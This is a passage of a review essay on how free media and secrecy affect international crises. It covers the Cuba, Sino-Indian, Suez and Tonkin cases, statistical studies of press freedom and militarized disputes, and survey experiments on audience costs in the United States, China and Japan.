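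But Casler and Jost were not trying to measure the effect of free media, and two crises with different opponents are little evidence for a general rule. Their reading of 1962 is also open to question. Indian troops attacked Chinese positions the day before the Geneva talks and fired on Chinese forces again soon afterwards. Nehru had chosen to push troops forward, even if he did not control the timing of each clash. Chinese officials who doubted his offer may have judged his overall policy fairly accurately. Arthur Lall, an Indian diplomat at Geneva, thought another round of talks might have prevented the war, but he could not know what Beijing would have accepted.

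Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from the same rivalry. Snyder and Borghard cite research on transcripts of a 1959 meeting at which China's Politburo discussed a rebellion in Tibet. According to this research, Mao Zedong did not understand India's pluralist politics and took all Indian criticism, including in the press, as a sign that the government backed the rebels. This is the error that sceptics predict, and the evidence for it comes from the rival's own records. According to a Chinese military historian, however, Mao thought Nehru was being belligerent to distract Indians from problems at home, which would mean that Mao did distinguish between the government and its public.

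China thus seems to have misread India through its newspapers in 1959 and through its diplomats in 1962. Closed states caused similar confusion. In the Cuban crisis, Moscow sent Washington contradictory messages within days of each other, and each side assumed the other's top leaders had approved every signal. In 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister ordered its nuclear forces to mobilise after misunderstanding what Mao wanted. The claim that free media are the main source of confusion therefore lacks support, although nobody has counted the errors from each source across a fair sample of crises.

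### What secrecy costs

Secrecy helped to start the Cuban crisis as well as to end it. American intelligence had thought a missile deployment highly unlikely, so Kennedy issued his warning only after the Soviets had made their decision. If Moscow had announced its plans in the spring, Washington could have objected before any missiles reached the island, and Khrushchev could have changed his mind without having to remove missiles already in place. The rumours that a Republican senator spread turned out to be closer to the truth than the official estimate, but a foreign reader could easily have dismissed them as partisan.

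Concealment can also create distrust when a government has to defend it. Nehru had liked Geneva partly because the ministers could meet there without attracting attention. When the contact became a public issue, he denied that Menon had negotiated with the Chinese. Casler and Jost find that Beijing took the denial as a rejection of further talks, which Nehru had not intended. Both secrecy and openness contributed to this failure, since a leader with no parliament to answer to would have had less need to deny anything. Nehru also faced harsh criticism at home after China rebuffed his July offer, and in August he told parliament there would be no more border talks.

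Secrecy helped cause the Suez war. Britain and France presented their ultimatum as a response to fighting between Israel and Egypt, but France had secretly invited Israel to invade so that the allies would have a pretext. Eden then misled Parliament about it. Critics attacked him far more for the deception and poor judgement than for backing down. In August, only 33 per cent of Britons had favoured military action if negotiations failed. An honest account of the plan would have made the war harder to launch, which is the kind of restraint Kant hoped for.

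Openness during the Suez crisis also weakened the British threat. President Nasser saw film of a large anti-war rally in London and, according to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, dropped a plan to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. Nasser benefited from watching a divided democracy in 1956, but doing the same in 1967 apparently helped to mislead him about Israel.

In August 1964, the Johnson administration told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers twice in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack almost certainly never happened, and the intelligence that cast doubt on it stayed secret. Congress authorised the use of force with only two senators voting against. Better public information would have deprived the president of a persuasive reason for entering the war, though the United States might have entered it anyway.

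Even successful secrecy had drawbacks. For years after the Cuban crisis, most Americans did not know that Kennedy had agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey, so they could believe that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat, a dangerous lesson to apply in the next confrontation.

Secrecy can also distort a message inside the government that sends it. In 1969 Nixon put nuclear forces on alert to press Moscow for help in ending the Vietnam War, but he did not tell his commanders why, and they carried out his orders selectively. The general in charge of the bombers avoided dispersing them, and the defence secretary, who thought the alert unwise, deliberately delayed parts of it.

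### What nobody wrote down

In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu are ambivalent about audience costs but doubt that archives can settle the matter. A leader who makes a public threat as a bargaining tactic has good reason not to record that motive, because the public would be less likely to react as the leader needed if it learned of the tactic. Some leaders may also act on instinct and never put their reasoning into words. The lack of a document is therefore poor evidence that a leader did not have the motive. They also criticise Snyder and Borghard's use of newspapers to look for public anger, since journalists may fail to report a broken threat.

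Robert Kennedy's handling of a Soviet letter shows how such gaps arise. Shortly after the Cuban settlement, the Soviet ambassador brought him a letter from Khrushchev that set out the Turkish trade. Kennedy handed it back because he did not want such a document to surface one day. Historians know of this mainly because the ambassador reported it to Moscow. The account of President Kennedy's last-resort plan at the United Nations likewise depends on what Rusk remembered twenty-five years later.

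Governments also choose which papers to release and when. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on a book by Trachtenberg, Schuker and Dülffer both praised his use of documents but questioned whether enough were available to support many of his arguments with confidence. The problem is worse for closed states, where scholars may have to infer a leader's whole view of a rival from a few transcripts. The availability of records also affects which cases scholars study. Casler and Jost chose theirs partly because good records survive on both sides, and governments that keep and release such records may not be typical.

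## Statistics on free media and armed disputes

Statistical studies reduce the problem of atypical cases by using every recorded dispute over several decades. Most use a catalogue of militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The version Schultz used lists 2,042 disputes between 1816 and 1992. Researchers usually take each pair of countries in each year, score how free both were, and check whether a dispute began between them.

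Some of these studies count how often countries get into disputes. Others examine what the two sides do once a dispute has begun, which bears more directly on whether openness makes crises worse.

### How often countries with free media clash

A free press may matter most when both countries have one. Van Belle (1997), in *Press Freedom and the Democratic Peace*, argued that when a democracy confronts a dictatorship, the democratic leader dominates the news at home because journalists dismiss the other side's reports as propaganda. The leader can then use the conflict to gain popularity. When two democracies are in a dispute, each country's journalists treat the other country's journalists as legitimate sources. Neither leader dominates the news, and the political damage from a war outweighs any popularity it might bring.

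On this account, the foreign voices that Finel and Lord treated as noise help restrain both governments. The Fashoda crisis fits only partly, because British and French newspapers often quoted each other to allege bad faith. Van Belle's argument also covers only conflicts the public knows about. He thought this could explain why democracies have sometimes run covert operations against each other.

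Choi and James (2007), in *Media Openness, Democracy and Militarized Interstate Disputes*, tested the effect of open media on pairs of states from 1950 to 1992. They found that media openness strongly reduced both disputes in general and fatal ones, even after they controlled for democratic institutions, economic ties and shared membership of international organisations. This is good evidence for the optimists, because it suggests that open media have an effect separate from those of elections and trade.

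More recently, Nord, Lundstedt and Lindberg (2024), in *Media Freedom, Democracy, and Security*, reached a similar conclusion using data from the V-Dem Institute, which scores countries on many aspects of democracy. They adapted a 2020 study by Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, which examined which feature of democracy keeps the peace, using data on 173 countries from 1900 to 2010. Hegre and his co-authors had found that a vigorous civil society was the strongest and most consistent explanation for peace. Checks and balances also mattered, but elections mattered only in combination with a strong civil society.

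Nord and her co-authors repeated the analysis with a measure of media freedom that combines censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship, bias against opposition parties, criticism of the government and the range of views in major outlets. The risk that two countries would begin a dispute that killed at least one person was much lower when both had freer media than when either had a low score. The effect was about as large as that of checks and balances.

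The pattern fits Van Belle's argument, since the benefit of one country's free media depended on whether the other's media were also free. The result is therefore less reassuring for an open country facing a closed rival. Nord and colleagues call the evidence strong but acknowledge that researchers have studied media freedom less than democracy and that the findings are less robust. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) commissioned their report through its Representative on Freedom of the Media, an office that exists to defend free media.

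### Separating free media from democracy

Countries with free media are nearly always democracies, so it is hard to tell whether democracy or free media keeps the peace. Nord and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9 between their indices of democracy and media freedom in 2023, and 0.89 for the period since 1900. Every democracy in 2023 scored above 0.64 on the media index, which runs from 0 to 1. Autocracies ranged from about 0 to 0.8, so some had fairly free media.

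This overlap between free media and democracy makes separate estimates of their effects imprecise. When two explanatory variables have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each one's estimated effect is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 5.3 times as large, so a researcher would need more than five times as much data to distinguish the two effects with the same precision.

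Van Belle and Oneal, whose figures Schultz cites, compared yes-or-no measures of press freedom and democracy for 1950 to 1992. In 86 per cent of cases, counting each country once a year, a country had both or neither. Any attempt to separate their effects depends heavily on the remaining 14 per cent. Choi and James's result covers the same years, so it probably depends a good deal on the countries that had one without the other. An autocracy that tolerates critical newspapers may well be milder than other autocracies in ways that also affect its foreign policy.

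Wars are too rare to establish whether free media make them more or less likely. Altman and colleagues found in 2021 that no two states scoring above 0.61 on V-Dem's democracy index had ever gone to war with each other. Democracies also have fairly free media, so these are largely the same pairs of states as those with free media. Because none of these pairs has fought a war, the data cannot show which of their shared features prevented it.

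Free countries also tend to have disputes over different issues. Gibler and Hutchison, in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, argue that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, the kind most likely to escalate to war, so their leaders can choose more carefully which crises to enter. If that is right, settled borders may account for some of the apparent benefit of free media. They may also make a free press easier to sustain, because a government under threat has more reason to censor.

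Schultz points out that even a reliable estimate of press freedom's effect would not show whether press freedom worked by informing foreign governments or by helping voters restrain their own. The usual press freedom scores measure what journalists can publish at home, but a foreign government may care more about whether its own country's reporters can get in. Bell's 2013 study of foreign media access addresses this more directly. But a government that expects a confrontation may expel foreign reporters beforehand, so a link between access and peace could have more than one explanation.

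### Whether targets resist

In a 1999 study, Schultz looked at behaviour after a dispute had begun. He examined whether the target answered the first threat or use of force with military action in 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980. In about half of these disputes, the target did not. If openness makes a democracy's threats easier to believe, targets should respond with force less often when a democracy starts the dispute.

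They did, at least outside the two world wars. The table gives his estimated chances of a military response when two neighbouring states have no alliance and the initiator wants a non-democratic target to change a policy.

| Initiator and target | Initiator not democratic | Initiator democratic |
|---|---|---|
| Major power against major power | 34% | 26% |
| Major power against minor power | 34% | 25% |
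| Minor power against major power | 42% | 33% |
| Minor power against minor power | 43% | 34% |

A democracy's target was 8 or 9 percentage points less likely to respond militarily, a drop of about a quarter. For a minor power, being a democracy had about as large an effect as becoming a major power. The effect appeared both before 1914 and during the Cold War, and did not seem to depend on whether the target was democratic. But when Schultz included disputes from the world wars, the estimate fell by more than half and he could no longer distinguish it from zero.

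To check whether democracies pick on countries that are unlikely to fight back, Schultz controlled for how likely each of the 126 target countries usually was to respond. The estimated effect of democracy fell by 30 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. This makes it less likely that democracies were choosing countries that rarely respond, but they could still have been choosing moments when normally defiant countries were weak.

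A more basic objection comes from *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012), which found that the standard datasets contain few successful democratic threats and that many of the events in them were not coercive threats. For example, a patrol boat that seizes a foreign trawler has used force, but its government may not be demanding anything. If the trawler's government sends no warship in reply, the datasets record that the target did not respond, but this doesn't show whether it would have believed a threat.

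Schultz had partly anticipated this. In about 27 per cent of his cases the initiator demanded no change, and leaving those out did not affect his results. But a state can want a neighbour's territory without having threatened war over it, so many of the remaining cases may not have been threats either. Schultz also accepted that a target that took no military action might have conceded, protested or ignored the affair.

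Downes and Sechser then used a dataset of explicit threats to use force unless the target changed its behaviour. Democracies' threats were no more successful than other states' threats, which is a serious problem for the claim that openness makes threats credible. The finding gives the pessimists only limited support, because they need evidence that open states do worse in crises, and Downes and Sechser found no difference.

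Democracies may also avoid threatening each other. *Ballots and Blackmail*, which also uses data on such military threats, finds that pairs of democracies are significantly less likely than other pairs to engage in coercive diplomacy. This suggests one answer to the puzzle raised by the formal models, in which two leaders with strong domestic audiences can easily lock themselves into war. This can happen only if both leaders make public threats, which pairs of democracies seldom do.

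### Why democracies differ

Democracies with equally free newspapers can respond very differently to public opinion. In *Looking for Democratic Constraint*, Baum and Potter (2015) use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. In the three months before the war, an average of 47 per cent of the British public opposed an attack and about a third supported one. Prime Minister Tony Blair still sent 45,000 troops. Canada and France stayed out, both citing domestic opposition as a main reason. Italy and Spain sent forces but withdrew them as opposition grew. All five countries had a free press, so press freedom alone cannot explain the difference.

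Baum and Potter argue that voters can restrain a leader only if two conditions are both met. There must be an independent opposition with an interest in exposing the leader's mistakes, because the media have little to report if no politician is willing to speak out. The media must also reach enough people for voters to hear about those mistakes. Baum and Potter also expect the media to make conflict less likely in some circumstances and more likely in others.

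Potter and Baum (2014) had already tested part of this argument in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, which examined whether states with both features fared better when they made threats or started disputes. Their summary, *In democracies an effective media and opposition are both needed*, describes a test on disputes from 1965 to 1999. They measured opposition by the effective number of parties in parliament, which gives larger parties more weight, and media reach by the number of televisions per 1,000 people. As in Schultz's study, the outcome was whether the target responded with military action.

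When a country had many parties, its targets responded less often as television ownership rose. Television ownership made no detectable difference when there were few parties, and the number of parties made no difference where few people had televisions. The paper infers that a democracy that lacks either many parties or widespread television ownership has hardly any more credibility than an autocracy.

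This interaction is harder to explain away than a simple correlation between freedom and peace. Rich countries own more televisions, but wealth alone would not obviously help only those with many parties. Still, the test provides little evidence about free media itself, because the study counts television sets without measuring whether they showed independent news or state propaganda. It also has the problem that Downes and Sechser identified, which is that a target may not respond militarily even when it doesn't believe a threat.

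If Potter and Baum are right, the usual comparison between free and unfree presses misses much of what matters. Rivals of a country with excellent newspapers but an opposition too weak to use them would read lively criticism of the government without learning much about whether its leader would be punished politically for retreating. In a crisis, this coverage would add noise without making the government's signals any clearer.

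### Why starting more disputes could mean more peace

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated each country's audience costs from its behaviour instead of using democracy scores as a stand-in. For 179 pairs of states that had been in at least one dispute, they recorded each side's actions every month from 1993 to 2007. They then looked for the costs that best explained when countries started disputes, stood firm or backed down, assuming that leaders anticipate what their rivals will do.

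In the model, raising a country's audience costs makes it more likely to start disputes in 81 per cent of cases, counting each country in a pair as a separate case. The country stands firm more often in 78 per cent of cases, and its opponent backs down more often in 75 per cent. Leaders start more disputes because they foresee that being unable to retreat easily makes them more likely to win.

Yet Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco conclude that larger audience costs in every country should increase peace worldwide. The two findings are compatible because rivals also look ahead. In 84 per cent of cases, raising a country's audience costs makes its opponent less likely to start a dispute. Suppose two countries each start ten disputes in a century. If one country's audience costs rise, it might start twelve and its opponent only five, so the total would fall from 20 to 17.

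With real data, raising one country's costs increased the long-run chance of peace in 65 per cent of cases, and raising both countries' costs together increased it in 80 per cent of pairs. For North and South Korea, raising both countries' costs by about two units, on a scale where most countries fall between 0 and 20, made peace about 8 percentage points more likely.

Israel and Lebanon were an exception. Larger audience costs for Lebanon made both sides less likely to start a dispute, but disputes lasted three to four months longer on average. The increase in length outweighed the drop in number, so a one-unit rise in Lebanon's audience costs reduced the chance of peace by 10 percentage points.

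These percentages come from raising audience costs in a model, not from observing 179 pairs of countries in which those costs actually rose. The sample leaves out countries that never entered a dispute and covers only the 15 years after the Cold War. The results are therefore stronger evidence that peace can increase overall despite aggression by one side than of how much it would increase.

The link between these costs and free media is also fairly weak. Across countries, the correlation between a free press and larger audience costs was 0.13, which could easily be due to chance. Press freedom mattered most in a small group of countries that were not strongly autocratic, had no international rival and did not directly elect their chief executive. In that group, countries with a free press had average costs of 17, compared with 11 for those without one.

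Having a rival mattered more, and it made audience costs smaller. South Korea, India and Israel all had moderate audience costs for a democracy, perhaps because voters who live under threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid a war. If so, countries in the most dangerous rivalries may be less prone to lock-in than we would expect from their free press. Smaller audience costs also weaken the optimists' hope that a free press will make threats more credible in those rivalries.

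Other estimates suggest that lock-in is more dangerous. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, studied disputes from the years between the two world wars and found that democratic leaders faced larger audience costs than other leaders. These costs could be so large that a leader would prefer war to concessions, especially in highly democratic states. Audience costs also gave a state more bargaining power. But Kurizaki and Whang assumed that audience costs vary linearly with a country's democracy score, so their study cannot show whether a free press or some other part of democracy was responsible.

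### Partial freedom

Jack Snyder and Karen Ballentine argued in *Nationalism and the Marketplace of Ideas* (1996) that the most dangerous condition may be somewhere between a controlled press and a fully free one. They rejected the assumption that open debate will expose nationalist myths once a government lifts censorship. In a newly opened society, they argued, powerful groups often still control the main broadcasters and now need popular support to keep their position. Audiences may be divided along ethnic lines and hear only their own side, and few professional journalists or independent institutions are able to correct false claims.

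Nationalism is then an attractive way to win support. Snyder and Ballentine pointed to Yugoslavia, where Slobodan Milošević used Serbian television to stir up fear of other nationalities, and to Rwanda, where extremist media flourished as the regime came under pressure to share power. They concluded that outsiders who promote unrestricted speech before these institutions exist may make conflict more likely.

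This argument differs from Finel and Lord's. Britain had a long-established free press when it confronted France at Fashoda, so partial freedom cannot explain what they thought went wrong there. Someone could believe that newly free media are dangerous and still expect mature free media to help keep the peace. Yugoslavia is also an ambiguous example, because Milošević's power over television was a remnant of state control, and more independent media might have weakened his campaign.

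Nord and colleagues found a pattern that seems to support Snyder and Ballentine. The risk of armed conflict within a country increases as its media freedom rises from zero to 0.42 on their index. Above that level the risk falls markedly, and it is lowest above 0.83. A plausible reason is that a half-open state gives opponents enough freedom to organise but represses them too much for peaceful compromise.

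That inverted U applies to conflict between a government and armed groups inside its borders. For disputes between states, the same report finds that the risk falls as media freedom rises in both countries, but it gives no similar test of whether the risk peaks at middle levels of freedom. The curve is therefore not evidence that partly free media cause international crises. Internal conflicts can still spread across borders, as Yugoslavia's did when it broke apart.

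The data also fail to match the theory because the curve compares levels of freedom, whereas Snyder and Ballentine were concerned with countries that had recently opened up. A country that has stayed at 0.42 for thirty years may be quite different from one that rose to it in three. Moreover, Nord and her co-authors counted 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and only 18 that were becoming more democratic. A country that is becoming more autocratic may still have experienced journalists, but its government may also control the largest broadcasters and want to win elections, which is much of what Snyder and Ballentine feared. A good test would compare how many disputes countries moving in each direction have with other states.

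### Rarer disputes and worse crises

Studies that count disputes among all pairs of countries measure something different from what Finel and Lord studied. Openness can make disputes and wars rarer while making each remaining dispute more likely to turn fatal.

Choi and James's finding that disputes and fatal disputes both fall fits this possibility, but it is equally consistent with openness making each dispute less dangerous. To tell which is right, researchers need to check whether openness reduces fatal disputes by a larger proportion than disputes in general. If it does, it also makes a typical dispute less likely to turn fatal.

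Some evidence from inside crises supports the optimists. Schultz describes a 1996 study in which Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart found that crises between democracies go through fewer stages of escalation than other crises. They would probably go through more if newspapers and parliaments regularly drove two open countries to keep exchanging threats. But crises between democracies may escalate less because democracies regard threats against each other as illegitimate, as Eyerman and Hart acknowledged, or because they quarrel over less important things, as Gibler and Hutchison's argument implies.

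Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also found that pairs of democracies were less inclined to fight wars, but found little evidence that they avoided crises. This seems to conflict with *Ballots and Blackmail*, though the two studies count different events. A crisis in the monthly data can involve a show of force without a demand, and the sample includes only pairs that had at least one dispute. If democracies do have crises but stop short of war, free media at least do not prevent them from avoiding war.

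None of these studies measured what newspapers printed during a dispute or how the rival's officials interpreted it. A country receives the same annual score whether its press demands war or calls for talks during a crisis. Researchers could test amplification more directly by recording the tone of coverage in a large sample of disputes and checking whether hostile articles came before or after escalation.

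The results are more useful for long-term decisions than for handling a crisis. A leader already in a confrontation cannot benefit from other disputes that openness prevented, and may reasonably want to negotiate in private.

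## Survey experiments on public pressure

Survey experiments can measure how voters react when their leader backs down in an imagined crisis, which annual press freedom scores cannot. Researchers write several versions of a short story that differ in one detail, give each version to a randomly chosen group, and ask everyone to rate the leader. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, party and temperament, so a large difference in their ratings must come from the detail that changed. With 500 people in each of two groups, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 percentage points.

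### What voters punish

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using a survey experiment with 1,127 American adults. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and in another the president threatened to push the invaders back by force. In both versions the invasion continued and the president sent no troops. About 33 per cent of respondents disapproved of the president who had said the country would stay out, and 49 per cent disapproved of the president who had made an empty threat. The 16-point difference is the audience cost. It appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation, as Fearon's model assumes.

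Tomz compared retreating from a threat with never having made one, but left out war, the option that matters most for credibility. A leader who has already made a threat must choose between retreat and war. Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out this gap in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* and ran two large experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome, including war. Suppose 60 per cent of voters approve of a president who stays out, 44 per cent of one who threatens and retreats, and 40 per cent of one who threatens and fights. The audience cost is 16 points, as in Tomz's survey, but fighting would lower approval by four points more than retreating, so a rival who knew this would have good reason to doubt the threat.

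People can also disapprove of an empty threat for different reasons. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, distinguish an inconsistency cost, which voters impose because the leader said one thing and did another, from a belligerence cost, which they impose because the leader threatened force at all. Comparing an empty threat with staying out cannot separate the two, because the president who broke his word was also the only one who made a threat. Adding a group that reads about a president who carries out a threat helps, because that president is belligerent but consistent. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

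A belligerence cost cannot make a threat credible. By the time the rival decides whether to believe the threat, the leader has already lost support for threatening force and cannot win it back by going to war. In the territorial dispute that illustrated lock-in, a threat was credible only if the penalty for backing down exceeded 10. If the total penalty is 15, as before, but 6 of it is punishment for having threatened force, only 9 depends on whether the leader fights, so the leader prefers to retreat. This removes one reason for optimists to believe public threats and for sceptics to fear lock-in.

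Kertzer and Brutger also found that the balance between these costs varies considerably with the leader's constituency. A leader whose supporters dislike force probably loses some of them by threatening it and may please them by backing down. This fits Eden's mild treatment after Suez.

*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) adds perceived incompetence as another possible source of disapproval and argues that the scenarios in earlier experiments did not separate these sources. If voters mainly dislike incompetence, a leader who can show that the retreat was sensible should avoid much of their disapproval.

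In experiments in 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president who backed down lost much less support after explaining that new information had changed the decision than after giving no such reason. In a real crisis, the opposition would call this an excuse, and reporters would ask what the new information was. Free media may therefore matter more for checking a leader's reasons for retreating than for making voters angry about the retreat. Such checking would punish leaders who bluff but leave honest ones some room to change course, which is a better result than either side in the debate usually expects.

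Public promises can also commit a leader to peace. Quek (2017), in *Type II Audience Costs*, measured what leaders lose by entering a conflict after promising to stay out. They lose support for breaking their word, as well as the extra support voters had given them for being peaceful. A rival should therefore find a public promise of restraint easier to believe than a private one.

### Retreat without a free press

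Chinese leaders face no competitive elections and control the news, so China is a good place to study whether public pressure depends on free media. Quek and Johnston (2017) used a 2015 survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in *Can China Back Down?* They measured how much people approved of a leader who made concessions, then tested five ways of presenting the retreat. Approval rose when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation.

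Approval fell below the starting level when the leader backed down under American military threats, and it fell furthest among nationalists and hawks. This is the humiliation that Kurizaki's model assumes. The result also weakens the idea that an open state can safely threaten a closed one because the closed state's censors will hide or excuse the retreat. Censors might manage that after a private warning, but they would have more trouble if an American president had made the threat on television.

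In a later experiment, *Untying Hands*, Quek (2022) looked for ways one government can make it easier for the other side's leader to retreat. Reassurance and appeals to shared norms helped. A counterthreat could also reduce public disapproval of a leader who backed down, perhaps because voters accept danger as a reason for caution. The counterthreat result is hard to reconcile with the anger at American threats in the earlier survey, unless Chinese respondents particularly resented American interference in a quarrel with Japan.

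Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran two survey experiments in China on how people react to their government's tough talk. One described an imaginary crisis and the other reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved when the government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, much as Americans had in Tomz's research. But they approved of vague bluster, even when no action followed. A government that controls its press can therefore gain popularity through hostile rhetoric without committing itself to act. Neighbouring countries still hear that rhetoric, so some of the increase in hostility that sceptics blame on free newspapers can happen without them.

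The Chinese government can also calm its public to some extent. Chan and Quek (2024), in *Managing Nationalism*, tested the persuasion techniques the government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The techniques made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings about the rival did not change. Highly patriotic citizens were harder to persuade, unless they could easily tell that the government was trying to do so.

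*Win-Win Deescalation* (Koo and Quek 2024) reports an experiment run during the trade war between China and the United States. The Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting its retreat as a win. But the American government could undermine this effort by presenting its own conduct as a win, even if America was the side backing down. Two leaders can most easily both claim victory when neither public hears the other leader's claim. Chinese censors can at least try to block the American claim, but the leaders of two open societies would need to agree beforehand on a description of the settlement that both publics can accept.

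A leader's justification for backing down may also work only at home. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, asked people in Japan about the country's real dispute with China. Justifications that protected a leader's support at home also limited how much the home public thought the country's reputation had suffered, but they generally did not reduce the damage to its reputation abroad. A leader who worries about the next crisis may therefore hesitate to back down even when the public is sympathetic.

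### How foreigners react to public anger

Amplification works only if hostility from one country hardens opinion in another. In survey experiments in China, Dafoe and colleagues (2022) found that foreign provocations could make citizens more determined to stand firm. This is only indirect evidence about the press, because a clash at sea is far more serious than an insulting editorial.

Chubb's (2024) findings in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* were closer to the sceptics' claim. Chubb surveyed 799 international affairs experts in Asia and several Western countries, who considered a crisis that China was at first handling privately and then learned about Chinese public opinion. According to Chubb, the publicity was more likely to push them towards approving a military response and standing firm against economic punishment than towards caution and compromise.

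American experts were initially the most confident that China would back down. After hearing about Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those in the six Asian countries to raise their estimates of China's resolve. In the simplest models, a government backs down when it learns that its rival is more resolved. Many of these experts seem to have believed that China was more resolved and still wanted to resist, which is more dangerous than overlooking Chinese opinion altogether.

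The publicity seemed less likely to provoke experts who spoke Chinese. This supports the optimists' hope that specialists learn to discount some of what they read. But the same experts favoured tougher policies in general, despite feeling warmer towards China.

The anger in this survey came from a country without free media. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* explains that Beijing has many ways to control public opinion, yet often tells foreigners that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise. Many governments now routinely monitor what Chinese people write about them online. Foreigners might treat the anger of a free public as more sincere, and therefore a stronger signal, or they might be more used to ignoring it. An experiment could test this by varying whether the angry country has a free press.

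People's feelings about a country may also affect how they judge its resolve. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, analysed a survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries who had considered a crisis between their own country and China. Dislike of China predicted a high estimate of its resolve about as well as beliefs about its military and economic strength did. Chubb suggests that displays of resolve may mainly convince people who are already hostile, and so entrench their opposition to compromise. But this is a correlation, and some people may dislike China because they expect it to use force.

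Experiments on whether observers believe democratic threats give the optimists mixed support. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), in *How do Observers Assess Resolve?*, found that ordinary Americans pay attention to a country's capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, but think democracies are less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision-makers agreed. Audience costs can't make a threat credible if the people who receive it assume that democracies lack resolve. However, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that public commitments did raise their estimates of a country's resolve, by an amount that depended on each member's general views on foreign policy.

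### Taking the rival's point of view

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel experiments in China and the United States to test a version of the optimists' hope that understanding a rival reduces fear (*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*). They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both publics, especially the Chinese one, with people overlooking how threatening their own side's defensive moves look to the rival.

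The researchers then prompted some respondents to consider the situation from the other country's side. This changed which policies they preferred, but often made them favour escalation over cooperation. The exercise could backfire when people saw a threat to their country's identity or goals.

People may have become more alarmed for a sensible reason. An American who imagines the dispute from Beijing may realise that Beijing feels threatened, conclude that it is likely to arm, and decide that the United States should arm too. Correcting misunderstandings about the other side's motives does not help much if that side's fear is itself dangerous. The prompt may also have let people rehearse what they already believed. *Putting Things in Perspective*, a working paper by Kertzer and Renshon, reports three experiments in which taking another perspective made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish.

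Reminders of reassuring facts did little better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider factors that scholars expect to reduce fear, including trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and the fact that the security dilemma affects both sides. None of these easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

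These results seriously weaken the claim that empathy will calm a rivalry. They do less damage to the case for openness, because the prompts gave people little new evidence about what the rival intended. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) agrees that imagining an adversary's view can worsen security-dilemma thinking when people already feel threatened, and recommends that officials look for information that could prove their assumptions wrong. Open societies supply far more of that information than closed ones. A fairer test of the optimists' claim would give some respondents a representative selection of the rival's newspapers and debates, and others only its official statements.

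Empathy had a better effect on a calmer subject, international agreements. Casler and Groves argue in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* that seeing an issue as other states see it increases support for such agreements, although party loyalty weakens the effect. Together with Abbe's review, this suggests that learning about another country is more likely to help between crises, before people feel threatened.

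A public that watches a rival closely may also lose patience with attempts at peace. In a survey experiment with 2,324 Americans, Han described a gradual improvement in relations with China in the South China Sea. Respondents supported de-escalation significantly less when China's cooperation was inconsistent or declining than when it was steady or growing. Cooperation between rivals is seldom steady, and detailed news coverage makes the setbacks visible. A government might find it easier to continue de-escalating if the public did not see them.

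### Secrecy and success

If voters strongly objected to secrecy, democratic leaders could not safely use the private channels recommended in several of the formal models. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) reports three experiments, each with 1,000 American adults. In each scenario, the US government intervened against a repressive dictator or in a civil war that threatened to spread, and either informed the public or kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated the government's actions on a seven-point scale, then rated the government again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

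Americans preferred openness only weakly, and cared far more about whether the operation succeeded. Myrick varied the scenarios to find circumstances in which secrecy would be unacceptable. In some, the government sent troops, or intervened even though more than 80 per cent of the public was opposed. In others, military experts agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome. The preference for openness was clearest when secrecy brought no advantage, but even then respondents would accept secrecy in return for success.

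Opinion polls had given a different impression. In a 2012 poll about stopping Iran from building a nuclear weapon, more Americans supported direct military action than covert action. Myrick points out that people may dislike covert action because they expect it to fail or to involve unsavoury methods. The experiments avoid part of this problem by telling all participants how the operation ended.

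A president who delays an announcement for a week, as Kennedy did over Cuba, therefore probably risks little if the crisis ends well. But voters' tolerance of secrecy that ends well also makes secrecy harder to control, because leaders who expect a secret operation to succeed have little to fear from voters, and leaders planning wars are often too confident. Myrick asked about covert intervention, however, and people may feel differently about a secret concession to an enemy.

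Secrecy can weaken democracies' restraint towards each other. In *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo, 2023), respondents supported covert intervention against democracies more than existing theories had assumed. This fits Van Belle's view of covert operations.

### From respondents to leaders

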